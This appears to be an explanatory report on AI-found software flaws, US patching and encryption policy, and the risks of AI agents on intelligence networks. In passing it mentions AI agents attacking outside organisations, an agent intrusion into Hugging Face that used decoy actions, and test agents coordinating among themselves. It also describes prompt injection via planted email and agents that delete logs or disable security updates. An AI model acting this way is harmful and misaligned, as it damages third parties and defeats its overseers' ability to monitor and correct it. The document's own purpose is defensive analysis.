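On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of the Mythos 5 model that attacked outsiders in the PyPI and AISI cases. Anthropic (2026) said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organizations whose software many others rely on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their products before attackers had anything similar. It did not release the model to the public. The program began with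 roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

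These discoveries reach agencies as patches to install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing for some time.

Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, and Mythos Preview's severity ratings tend to be too high. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 open-source software flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed that only 62.4% were high or critical.

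### A better model or a bigger search

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Someone looking for flaws might notice that a program can write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. To exploit that error, an attacker has to craft input that makes the program do something useful to them, such as run their commands. In June the research group Epoch AI looked at the public evidence for each skill separately.

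For exploitation, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

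The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Epoch found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a large gain in ability, but the partners were also searching much more than before because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million worth of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

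Two cases support that doubt. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, downloadable models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

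Agencies have to install the resulting patches whether better models or bigger budgets led to the discoveries. The cause matters more for predicting attacks. If money and effort explain most of the surge, attackers with older models could also find plenty of flaws. The jump in models' ability to exploit flaws is better established, and it is probably the stronger argument for patching quickly, because it leaves less work for an attacker who learns of a flaw from its patch.

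### Discoveries and repairs by November

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software and publishes running totals. Its totals for 2 November cover all its Claude models and flaws of every severity (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
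| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only about 12% of the reported findings had a patch that Anthropic knew of. This figure somewhat understates the maintainers' progress, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent them without an outside check are false alarms, and because Anthropic can miss unannounced patches. Anthropic also had to correct its count of reports. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number fell between October and November mainly because many were duplicates.

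Still, the main limit is people. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports had come through their review. Some of the rest were already known, and others were waiting for somebody to write them up. Many maintainers are volunteers. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down.

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic's first explanation for the low number was that most of the 90-day periods had only just begun. That is less convincing after another five months, with the share of all reported flaws that have been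 patched still at 12%. Its other explanation, that the people who write patches were already overloaded, has held up better.

Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint about trust. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later releases those details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic did not invent the finding afterwards, but not how important the finding is. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch's evidence supports doubt about this, but not a flat denial.

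On a rough check against the totals, Cossa's "at least two years" looks reasonable. Maintainers patched at most 554 findings between 22 May and 2 November, or about 100 a month. At that rate, the 4,458 findings still unpatched would take more than three and a half years to clear, even if nobody reported another. The true time is probably shorter, because some reports are mistaken and AI can help to write patches. Companies that repair their own code are already much faster. Customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of a new Anthropic security product. But commercial products often contain open-source components, so agencies will also be installing some of the maintainers' slower repairs.

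### An illustrative backlog

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency learns of 50 serious flaws a month and takes 30 days to patch each one. About 50 flaws are then open at any time, because the number open equals the number of new flaws per day multiplied by the days each stays open. If discovery triples to 150 a month and each patch still takes 30 days, about 150 are open. To get back to 50, the agency has to patch each flaw in 10 days.

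Fixing a flaw may take longer than 30 days. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median at 43 days, according to Paubox, an email security company. An agency that took 43 days to fix each flaw would have about 72 unfixed at any time before discovery tripled and 215 afterwards.

The example also assumes that the staff can install three times as many patches. If they can only manage 50 a month, the backlog will grow by 100 every month instead of settling at 150, and will pass 2,400 within two years. This better matches what Greenwell seems to be worried about, since his staff are already working hard and the number of patches is still rising.

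Not all 2,400 flaws are equally urgent, because a minor flaw on an isolated machine can wait but a single flaw on a public server may be an emergency. The number of open flaws is therefore a poor measure of danger, and choosing the right ones to fix first may help more than raising the average patching speed.

### Patching without downtime

Greenwell wants products that agencies can "dynamically patch literally at a moment's notice". Some of the technology exists. Linux, an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, supports live patching of its kernel, the core program that controls the machine. The system loads a corrected version of the faulty code into memory and switches to it without a restart.

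Live patching works best for small corrections. If a patch changes how a program arranges its data, the running copy still holds data in the old arrangement, so engineers usually have to restart the program. Many applications and devices don't support live patching.

An agency can also run a service on several machines and patch them one at a time while the others keep it running. Breaking Defense paraphrased Greenwell as calling for "resilient architectures", which probably refers to designs like this. These designs need spare equipment and software that can move its work between machines, which older systems often lack. When there is no patch yet, staff can sometimes put a filter in front of the vulnerable program to block known forms of the attack, but an attacker may find a form the filter doesn't recognize.

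These methods reduce or avoid the interruption, but the agency still has to wait for a working patch and check whether it breaks anything. Fast installation can spread a bad patch to every machine before anyone notices, and this risk grows when agents make the changes automatically.

Careful scheduling is already possible. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, a technology chief at US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, said that when Russia's war in Ukraine began, the command's first thought was to "just stop patching". Officials decided that this was untenable and set up a team to review every authorized interruption. She compared patching to maintaining a submarine or an aircraft, which also has to leave service from time to time so that people can trust it. This is a fair answer to Greenwell, although a submarine's crew can plan maintenance months ahead, while network staff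 may now have only days to plan a patch.

Most of these steps take longer on classified networks, because their machines can't download a patch directly from the maker's website. Staff have to bring it in through a controlled transfer, check it for malware and often test it on a separate copy of the system. If the patch fails, the maker's engineers may lack the security clearance to look at the problem. For old systems, there may be no new patches to bring in. The agency can then restrict access to the old system until it can afford a replacement.

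Isolation from the internet gives classified networks some protection in return, since most outsiders can't reach their flaws directly. Patching also does less against intruders already inside a network. According to Paubox, CISA has observed that these intruders typically rely on the network's own administrative tools rather than on flaws in products. Defending against them requires other measures, such as dividing up the network and requiring stronger proof of identity.

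### Three days for civilian agencies

On 10 June CISA ordered civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ranks each flaw by whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate every step of the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control.

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw in an internet-facing system if attackers are already exploiting it and can automate the attack, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. They have up to two weeks if the attack can't be automated and would not give full control. The least urgent repairs can wait until the next major upgrade. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait, so the directive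 calls for better prioritization more than for faster repair of all flaws.

For flaws that could give an attacker total control, staff also have to check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder. Restarting a machine to patch it erases its memory, including any evidence of an intrusion. CISA's guidance is therefore to save that evidence before patching, ideally all within 24 hours, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

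CISA gave agencies until 7 December 2026, 180 days, to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. CISA officials said agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" about achieving it across more than a hundred agencies. He also expected three-day cases to be frequent, despite the 1% figure.

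Cybersecurity Dive noted that software makers sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch. An agency that can't patch a device in time has to disconnect it, so the deadline could cause the kind of outage that Greenwell wants to avoid.

But his networks are largely outside the directive. It exempts national security systems, which include the classified networks that the intelligence CIOs run, and certain other military and intelligence systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), also from June, covers national security systems separately. It re-established a four-member committee that can issue binding security rules for them. The director of national intelligence acts on the committee through the IC CIO, so Cossa helps write the rules he must follow. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can issue emergency directives, including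 ones that require immediate changes to a system, according to the National Law Review.

The memorandum sets no deadline for patching. It requires every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, but the agency has to update it only once a year, and the inventory must include little more than a count of the systems. That falls well short of what Cossa asked for in Tampa. Knowing that an agency has 400 systems doesn't help someone find every server running one flawed program within three days. CISA's directive is stricter on this point because it requires civilian agencies to continuously identify everything that outsiders can reach.

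### Gold Eagle

The government has also tried to speed up the handling of newly discovered flaws. An executive order of 2 June created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can report vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The White House announced its launch in July, promising patches "at a speed and scale never seen before" but giving no figures (White House, 2026). *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA and the Treasury Department launched Gold Eagle's software tool in August, around the time of the Tampa conference.

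The tool works inside VINCE, the platform that CISA already used to coordinate reports between finders and software makers. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes how it helps CISA do the first sorting. This could prevent a lot of wasted effort, because several organizations using similar models to search the same code will often find the same flaw. Anthropic by itself sent maintainers many duplicates.

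Companies may not want to take part. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO that it was unclear what legal protection a company would get for reporting a flaw voluntarily. Reporting is riskiest when no fix exists yet, which is also when a report would help the government most.

Gold Eagle also does little to speed up the slowest stages, which are writing patches and getting agencies to install them. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports from Anthropic by November and had patched 629 of them, so delivering valid reports faster could just lengthen their queue. Better sorting will help if it puts the few urgent flaws first.

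### The December findings in cryptography

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. A patch to wolfSSL's code fixed the flaw.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A product can follow an affected algorithm perfectly and still be weak. Its maker has to replace the algorithm, because correcting a few lines of code won't fix the weakness.

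In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and that they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

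Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without knowing the algorithms. But The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had supported the companies' account, confirming that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either. On 2 December the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards. Mathew had made much the same appeal in Tampa four months earlier.

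Moving a network to a new cryptographic algorithm takes much longer than installing an ordinary patch. Both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm, so an agency can't switch off the old one until everyone it communicates with is ready. Staff have to issue new keys and certificates, and some equipment has the old algorithm built into its chips. They also have to find every use of the old algorithm, which is harder than listing their software because cryptography is often embedded in other products. The June memorandum puts the NSA's director in charge of minimum cryptographic requirements for national security systems, so the intelligence agencies at least have a single authority on what to adopt.

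Agencies may have to change algorithms more than once. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum algorithms. Agencies buying equipment now would benefit from choosing products whose algorithms they can replace later.

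An adversary can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it learns how to read them, a risk that doesn't apply to most software flaws. A new algorithm protects only what an agency sends after adopting it, so every month of delay adds to the messages that the adversary may eventually decrypt.

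## AI agents on the intelligence agencies' shared network

Patches and new encryption protect a network against intruders, but in Tampa, Mathew was also worried about AI agents that the agencies install themselves. His example was JWICS, which carries top-secret email, reports, images and video between government organizations and has no open connection to the public internet. People normally use it in rooms built so that outsiders can't see or hear inside.

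The DIA runs JWICS. As the agency's deputy CIO, Mathew led a modernization of the network that included setting up a command center for it (Bennet, 2026, *DIA CIO Calls for Adoption of Agile, Data-Centric Modernization Models*).

Roughly 600 organizations connect to the network, but the intelligence community has only 18 members. The rest are presumably military commands, offices in other government departments and separate parts of the larger agencies, depending on what Mathew counts as an organization. The DIA manages the network, but each organization usually has its own staff, computers and rules about who can change what. It would be very hard for any single office to check every agent these organizations might install.

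One mistake would not necessarily reach all 600 organizations, because two organizations can be on the same network without ever using each other's systems. Most pairs probably exchange very little. The risk is greatest in services that many organizations share, such as a directory that other systems use to check who a user is and what that person may see. A fault there can affect organizations that have never dealt with the one that caused it.

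### An agent that is already inside

An agent that an agency has installed on JWICS doesn't have to cross the gap between the internet and the network before doing damage, as an outside hacker would. Its model runs on servers inside the network, and other systems accept its requests because they recognize its account. Defenses at the edge of the network monitor traffic entering and leaving, so they may not detect anything unusual while the agent changes or deletes something inside.

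The agent doesn't need the internet to coordinate with other agents either, as the message board of OpenAI's test agents showed.

Outsiders can also influence an agent they have no direct access to. Intelligence agencies copy huge amounts of outside material onto their classified networks, including news articles and social media posts. A language model can wrongly treat text it processes as an instruction, and planting text for this purpose is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a malicious email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The directorate wrote this guidance with CISA, the NSA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

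The network's separation from the public internet still limits this kind of attack, because the agent can't send stolen files over the internet and the attacker can't see whether the planted text worked. But an attacker who only wants to cause disruption doesn't need a reply, and an agency's own agent may make a mistake without any attacker being involved.

### Bad settings, bad instructions and unapproved agents

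According to Shrader, Mathew was worried about a "misconfigured or under-instructed agent", which covers two faults. A misconfigured agent can do more than its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs patches and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which might have shown an intrusion, because its settings allow it to.

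An under-instructed agent may have sensible permissions but an incomplete goal. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running disables security updates because they cause restarts. It would be dangerous to give an agent Greenwell's point about downtime without adding that the patches must still be installed.

Even specialists make both kinds of mistake. Anthropic's test models had internet access that Anthropic thought they lacked, and some of AISI's instructions accidentally ruled out the intended solution.

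Mathew's "shadow AI agents" are agents that an agency doesn't know about and so can't review. An unapproved agent is usually a bigger risk than an unapproved program because it can use an employee's access to take actions the employee never thought of.

The Marine Corps already has a version of this problem. Its AI lead, Christopher Clark, said at an event that Marines who previously couldn't write software are now building tools that go through their email, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*. "The agent has access to everything the Marine has access to," he said. Will Erb, who runs software company FileVine's federal business, said at the same event that a poorly restricted agent is in effect "an adverse actor inside your system".

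Clark wasn't talking about JWICS, where building an unapproved agent is probably much harder, because employees can't download tools from the internet or call a commercial AI service. But the DIA's chief AI officer, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, expects intelligence analysts to be able to build their own agents one day, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. An approved way to build agents would reduce the temptation to use unapproved ones, but it would also give the agency many more agents to track.

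### A hypothetical failure

Suppose an agency runs a user directory on JWICS that 200 other organizations rely on. When somebody tries to open a restricted file, the system holding it checks the directory to see whether that person has permission. The directory has become slow, so the agency tells an agent to remove unused accounts. An administrator gives the agent full control of the directory because working out exactly which records it needs would take a week.

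The agent treats any account without a login in the past 90 days as unused. It finds 30,000 and deletes them within minutes. Most are abandoned, but some belong to programs that run twice a year or to staff on long deployments. One organization records its logins somewhere else, so all of its accounts look unused.

Systems across the network start denying users access. Analysts at the organization that has lost all its accounts can't open anything. A program that copies new reports from one agency to another also stops, and the agencies that rely on it keep working from old reports without realizing it. Each help desk sees a fault in its own systems but not the cause.

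At one of the affected organizations, a second agent is responsible for making sure reports keep arriving. It switches to a month-old copy of the permissions, which still lists people who have since lost their clearances, so the outage becomes a security breach as well. Nobody has attacked the network, and both agents have used only the access they were given.

Narrower permissions would have prevented most of this. If the agent had been able to change only its own agency's accounts, the 200 other organizations would have kept theirs. If it had been able to disable accounts but not delete them, staff could have restored them quickly. A rule that a person must approve any change to more than 50 accounts would have given someone the chance to ask why an entire organization appeared inactive.

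Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only specified traffic between them, which keeps a problem in one part from spreading. It would offer limited protection here because the 200 organizations need to reach the directory to do their work, so any sensible segmentation would let them. The agency would have to divide the directory itself. If it ran ten separate copies, each serving 20 organizations, and gave the agent access to one at a time, the first mistake would affect at most 20 organizations. The agency would then have to maintain ten directories and keep them consistent.

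The published accounts of the Tampa conference give no example of such a failure on JWICS, although OpenAI's test agents brought down a shared service in July just by overloading it. Mathew's scenario is plausible, but trouble across hundreds of organizations would be an unusually bad case.

### From chatbots to agents

The public evidence suggests few agents are running on JWICS so far. The DIA has put a language model called ChatDIA on the network, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Agentic AI Is Becoming the IC's Most Critical New Capability*. All 18 intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA system that summarizes publicly available information. Unlike a chatbot, which relies on an analyst to act on its answers, an agent can act on its own wrong answer.

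*Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the DIA is updating ChatDIA to support agents. The update accompanies a 90-day effort to build the agency's first organization-wide AI platform. The effort was under way by 13 August and should have ended by mid-November if it kept to schedule. AFCEA quotes Kinney as saying the aim is to build an "ecosystem" of open, interchangeable parts, with ChatDIA as the gateway.

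The DIA is also adopting the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Without a common standard, programmers have to write a separate connector for each combination of application and dataset, so ten applications and 50 datasets could need 500 connectors. With MCP, each application and each dataset needs only one, so 60 would be enough. The application reaches a dataset through a small program called an MCP server, which lists the available actions, such as searching the records or adding a new one.

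That saving is appealing, but it also makes permissions more important. Once a dataset has an MCP server, connecting another agent to it takes little technical work, so the main safeguard is deciding whether to allow the connection. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that a tool can send instructions back to the model that called it, and that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions over better tools with dull ones.

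Kinney's plan is fairly cautious. Edwards reported that the DIA intends to connect agents to some of its older datasets first and move on to particular intelligence missions later. This should expose some problems early, although old data on a top-secret network can still be very sensitive. Kinney also said the agency was considering how its agents should interact with each other, which he called a matter of "tradecraft" that needed more work. By August, the DIA had apparently not decided how to handle the problem that worried Mathew most.

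The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that AI "coworkers" would help analysts with basic tasks such as drafting and editing, and that officers would manage teams of agents within ten years. In June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency couldn't "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" to new technologies.

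The president wants agencies to adopt AI even faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directed them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers.

The same memorandum requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense for a military that doesn't want a supplier switching off its tools in a war, but it means agencies will need their own people watching for misbehavior and ready to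 stop an agent, since they can't count on the supplier to do so.

Securing agents feels manageable today largely because most organizations don't yet have any running on their networks, James Grimsley of US Transportation Command, which moves the military's troops and supplies, said at the conference, in Shrader's paraphrase. That fits Kinney's comment to GovCIO Media & Research that his agency and the wider government are in "the very early stages" with AI. Being this early is mildly encouraging, because identities and permissions are much easier to set up before hundreds of agents depend on the old arrangements.

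### Identities, permissions and registries

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May is detailed but doesn't require agencies to do anything. CISA (2026) calls its contents "actionable recommendations". The main advice is never to give an agent broad access, particularly to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

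An agency that took this advice literally would put hardly any agents on JWICS, because almost everything on a top-secret network is sensitive. The NSA helped write the advice, and five weeks later the White House told the NSA and other agencies to speed up. An agency can still follow both by giving analysts the newest model in a chat window while limiting agents to a short list of tasks, and Kinney's staged plan is a reasonable attempt to do something like that. But managers are mostly under pressure to move quickly, because they have to follow White House orders, while the guidance is only advisory.

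The guidance's limits start with identity. Each agent should have its own account, with its own cryptographic keys to prove which agent it is. If an agent uses an employee's login, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them took an action. Mallory Sword Glenn of Okta, which sells identity software, told GovCIO Media & Research's forum that agents often lack valid identities of their own, and that the problem grows as agents create other agents. Because "we can't send an AI agent to jail", as she put it, an investigator then has to trace each step back to a responsible person.

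Separate identities make it possible to apply least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The guidance adds that an agent's access should expire when the job is finished and that agents should never be able to change their own permissions. It also calls for systems to check permission at each request, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date. People should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting important records, and the system's designers, rather than the agent, should decide which actions those are.

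A registry lists what an organization has allowed. Shrader says Strategic Command is building one that covers every AI model in its environment and tracks when each was last used or changed. This is a good start, but a list of models doesn't identify the agents running on them. Hundreds of agents can run on one model, as they did in OpenAI's test, and each may have different permissions. The Marine Corps is planning a registry of agents, which should show who has each one and who is using it. Clark hopes it will also reduce the number of agents.

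Leaving an unapproved agent off the registry doesn't block it, so the guidance recommends that systems refuse access to any agent that isn't registered and that staff regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. This is part of zero trust, a security design that checks every user, device and program at each request instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. Mathew described a version in which systems deny access by default and the origin of a piece of data determines who and what may see it.

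Zero trust suits JWICS well because it doesn't treat the inside of the network as safe. But constant identity checks are of limited use if permissions are too broad. In the hypothetical case, zero trust would still have approved every request, because the first agent had a valid account and full control of the directory.

Logging helps when the other measures fail, but only if the agent can't edit the logs. The guidance recommends keeping agents where they have no write access to the logs. It also notes that agents produce very long, repetitive records and can act faster than people can follow. Grimsley wanted enough automation to confirm that each agent is behaving as expected, which would leave agencies relying on software to monitor the agents.

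The spy agencies' zero trust strategy is already in place, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026). In August, however, the DIA's director, Lt. Gen. James Adams, listed "mature zero trust implementation" and improvements to JWICS among the things his agency still needed help with (Jamison, *DIA, SOCOM Leaders Call for Faster Intel, Secure Networks*, 2026).

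| Measure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Zero trust strategy for the intelligence community | Rolled out by March 2026; DIA still seeking help with implementation in August | ODNI, Jamison |
| Strategic Command's registry of AI models | Being built in August 2026 | Shrader |
| Marine Corps registry of AI agents | Planned for use by the end of 2026 | GovCIO Media & Research |
| Intelligence community framework and standards for AI | In development in March 2026 | ODNI |
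| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Ordered, due 3 September 2026 | White House |
| Baseline AI security practices | Ordered, due for review 3 October 2026 | White House |
| Separate identities, least privilege and protected logs for agents | Recommended in May 2026, not binding | Australian Signals Directorate |

The June memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance, and allowed 90 days for a new governance policy. When Mathew called for clear boundaries on 10 August, agencies were under orders to adopt the newest models without delay, but the policy for governing them wasn't due for another three weeks. The baseline security practices had the same deadline as the faster purchasing, and officials then had to review the practices before publication.

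In the meantime, agencies had their own internal policies. The White House's separate June memorandum on securing national security systems also makes National Institute of Standards and Technology standards the minimum for those systems unless the governing committee decides otherwise. Those standards already cover least privilege and logging, and they apply to software as well as people. But the memorandum doesn't mention AI agents, and general rules about accounts don't settle how much an agent should be able to do without asking permission.

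That memorandum also gave the NSA's director until 11 August, the day after the panel, to recommend which incidents agencies must report. The threshold matters for cases like the deleted accounts, because staff looking for hackers might treat an agent's mistake as an ordinary outage, fix it and tell nobody outside their agency. The White House's AI memorandum defines AI incident response broadly enough to include technical malfunctions and unintentional data loss. If the reporting rules use a similarly broad definition, organizations on JWICS would be much more likely to learn from one another's failures.

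## Automated defense at the DIA and NGA

Mathew wanted limits on the agencies' own agents, but he and Chatelain also wanted software to do more to defend the networks. Their proposals depend on telemetry, the data that machines record about their own activity. A router records which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. A server records each login, and a laptop records each program that starts.

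Detection software searches these records for signs of an attack. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as raising an alert when an account fails to log in 50 times and then succeeds. Other software learns what is normal for each machine and flags anything unusual, such as a printer contacting the user directory. Rules are fast and easy to explain, but they miss attacks that the people who wrote them didn't anticipate. Learned baselines can catch unfamiliar methods but also flag a lot of harmless activity.

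A single alert is often ambiguous, so it helps to connect several. A login at 3 a.m., a new administrator account and a large download may each have an innocent explanation, but probably not if all three happen on one server within ten minutes. An attack may also show signs of being AI-driven, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says include actions running in parallel, repeated actions and made-up details in the logs.

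GovCIO Media & Research reported that, at the time of the conference, the NGA was beginning to use AI to detect unusual activity on its systems while keeping human oversight. When Chatelain spoke of responding within microseconds, he was therefore probably describing a goal rather than a system he already runs.

### What "microseconds" could mean

A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 meters in a microsecond. In ten microseconds it can reach a machine a kilometer away and return, with no time left for processing. A response within microseconds therefore has to happen in, or very close to, the equipment that carries the traffic.

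That equipment can respond fast enough if the decision is simple. A firewall chip can compare each packet with a list of conditions and drop the packets that match. A language model typically takes several seconds to read an alert and write a short verdict. In five seconds, a ten-gigabit link can carry about six gigabytes, which may be all the data an attacker wants to steal.

| Who or what responds | Rough time needed | What it can judge |
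|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in a firewall | Microseconds | Whether traffic meets a condition that someone set earlier |
| Small statistical model | Microseconds to milliseconds | How unusual an event is |
| Language model | Seconds to minutes | Whether several alerts belong to one attack |
| Person | Minutes to days | Whether stopping the attack is worth the disruption |

The most plausible design uses all of these. A person or a language model studies an attack and writes a rule, which firewalls then apply to later traffic in microseconds. Chatelain's pacemaker fits this design because a cardiologist chooses the settings in advance and the device makes only small corrections. In Shrader's account, Mathew called for "AI-assisted" response within microseconds, which could also mean that AI helps write the rules beforehand.

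In September 2025, the head of the NGA said defenders needed AI tools against AI-powered attacks but could also use more "good old-fashioned automation", according to Defense One's *Fight AI-powered cyber attacks with AI tools, intelligence leaders say* (2025).

### A billion harmless events

An automatic defense can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose an agency's systems record a billion harmless events a day and the defense wrongly blocks one in a million of them, or 1,000 a day. If there are also 100 real attacks a day and the defense catches them all, it blocks 1,100 events, and about 9% of its blocks are right. With ten attacks a day, the share drops to about 1%. To be right half the time with 100 attacks a day, the defense would have to wrongly block just one in ten million harmless events.

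The harm from 1,000 errors depends on what each block does. If it delays a connection by a few seconds, hardly anyone will notice, but if it locks an analyst out until the help desk opens, the agency will soon switch the system off. So the fastest responses should also be the mildest, such as pausing a connection or asking a user to log in again.

The errors probably won't be spread evenly over time. An employee who opens hundreds of unfamiliar files at midnight may be stealing them or working on a crisis, and the telemetry can look the same in both cases. A defense trained on activity from a quiet month could therefore make the most mistakes during a crisis, causing the outage Greenwell fears when senior leaders most need their information. An attacker who understands the system could also provoke it into cutting off a harmless server.

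A slower check makes the blocks more accurate. Suppose a language model reviews the 1,100 blocks and releases 900 of the 1,000 harmless events and five of the 100 attacks. About 49% of the remaining blocks are then correct, but five attacks get through and harmless users wait a few seconds. A model can easily review 1,100 events a day, but reviewing all billion events would mean judging more than 11,000 every second.

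### How well AI defenders have done

Companies already use AI for this second check. ECS Federal, a contractor that monitors networks for several customers, described its system in AFCEA's *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026), a booklet of industry proposals for a military technology conference. Each analyst had been handling more than 2,500 alerts a month, or about four minutes of working time per alert. AI agents now investigate every alert immediately and close 70% of them without an analyst.

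ECS says the agents close these alerts safely, but it doesn't report how many of the closed alerts were real attacks. An agency would need that number before copying the system, because closing 70% of alerts saves the same amount of time even if some of them are real attacks.

Hugging Face's experience is better evidence, because its defenses faced a real attack by AI agents. The language model that sorted its security alerts helped it catch the break-in. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later reported that the system had not raised the severity of the alerts as it should have, so they were never connected while the attack was running.

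The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday, and the company cut off their access the following Monday, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Because the agents took hours to spread between clusters, a response within ten minutes of the first clear alert would probably have prevented most of the damage, and a response within microseconds would have added little. Hugging Face's remedy mostly focused on getting people to respond sooner. It changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

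AI was more clearly useful after the attack. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, some of them decoys. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 both to detect the attack and to understand it, but the company's disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only in the later analysis.

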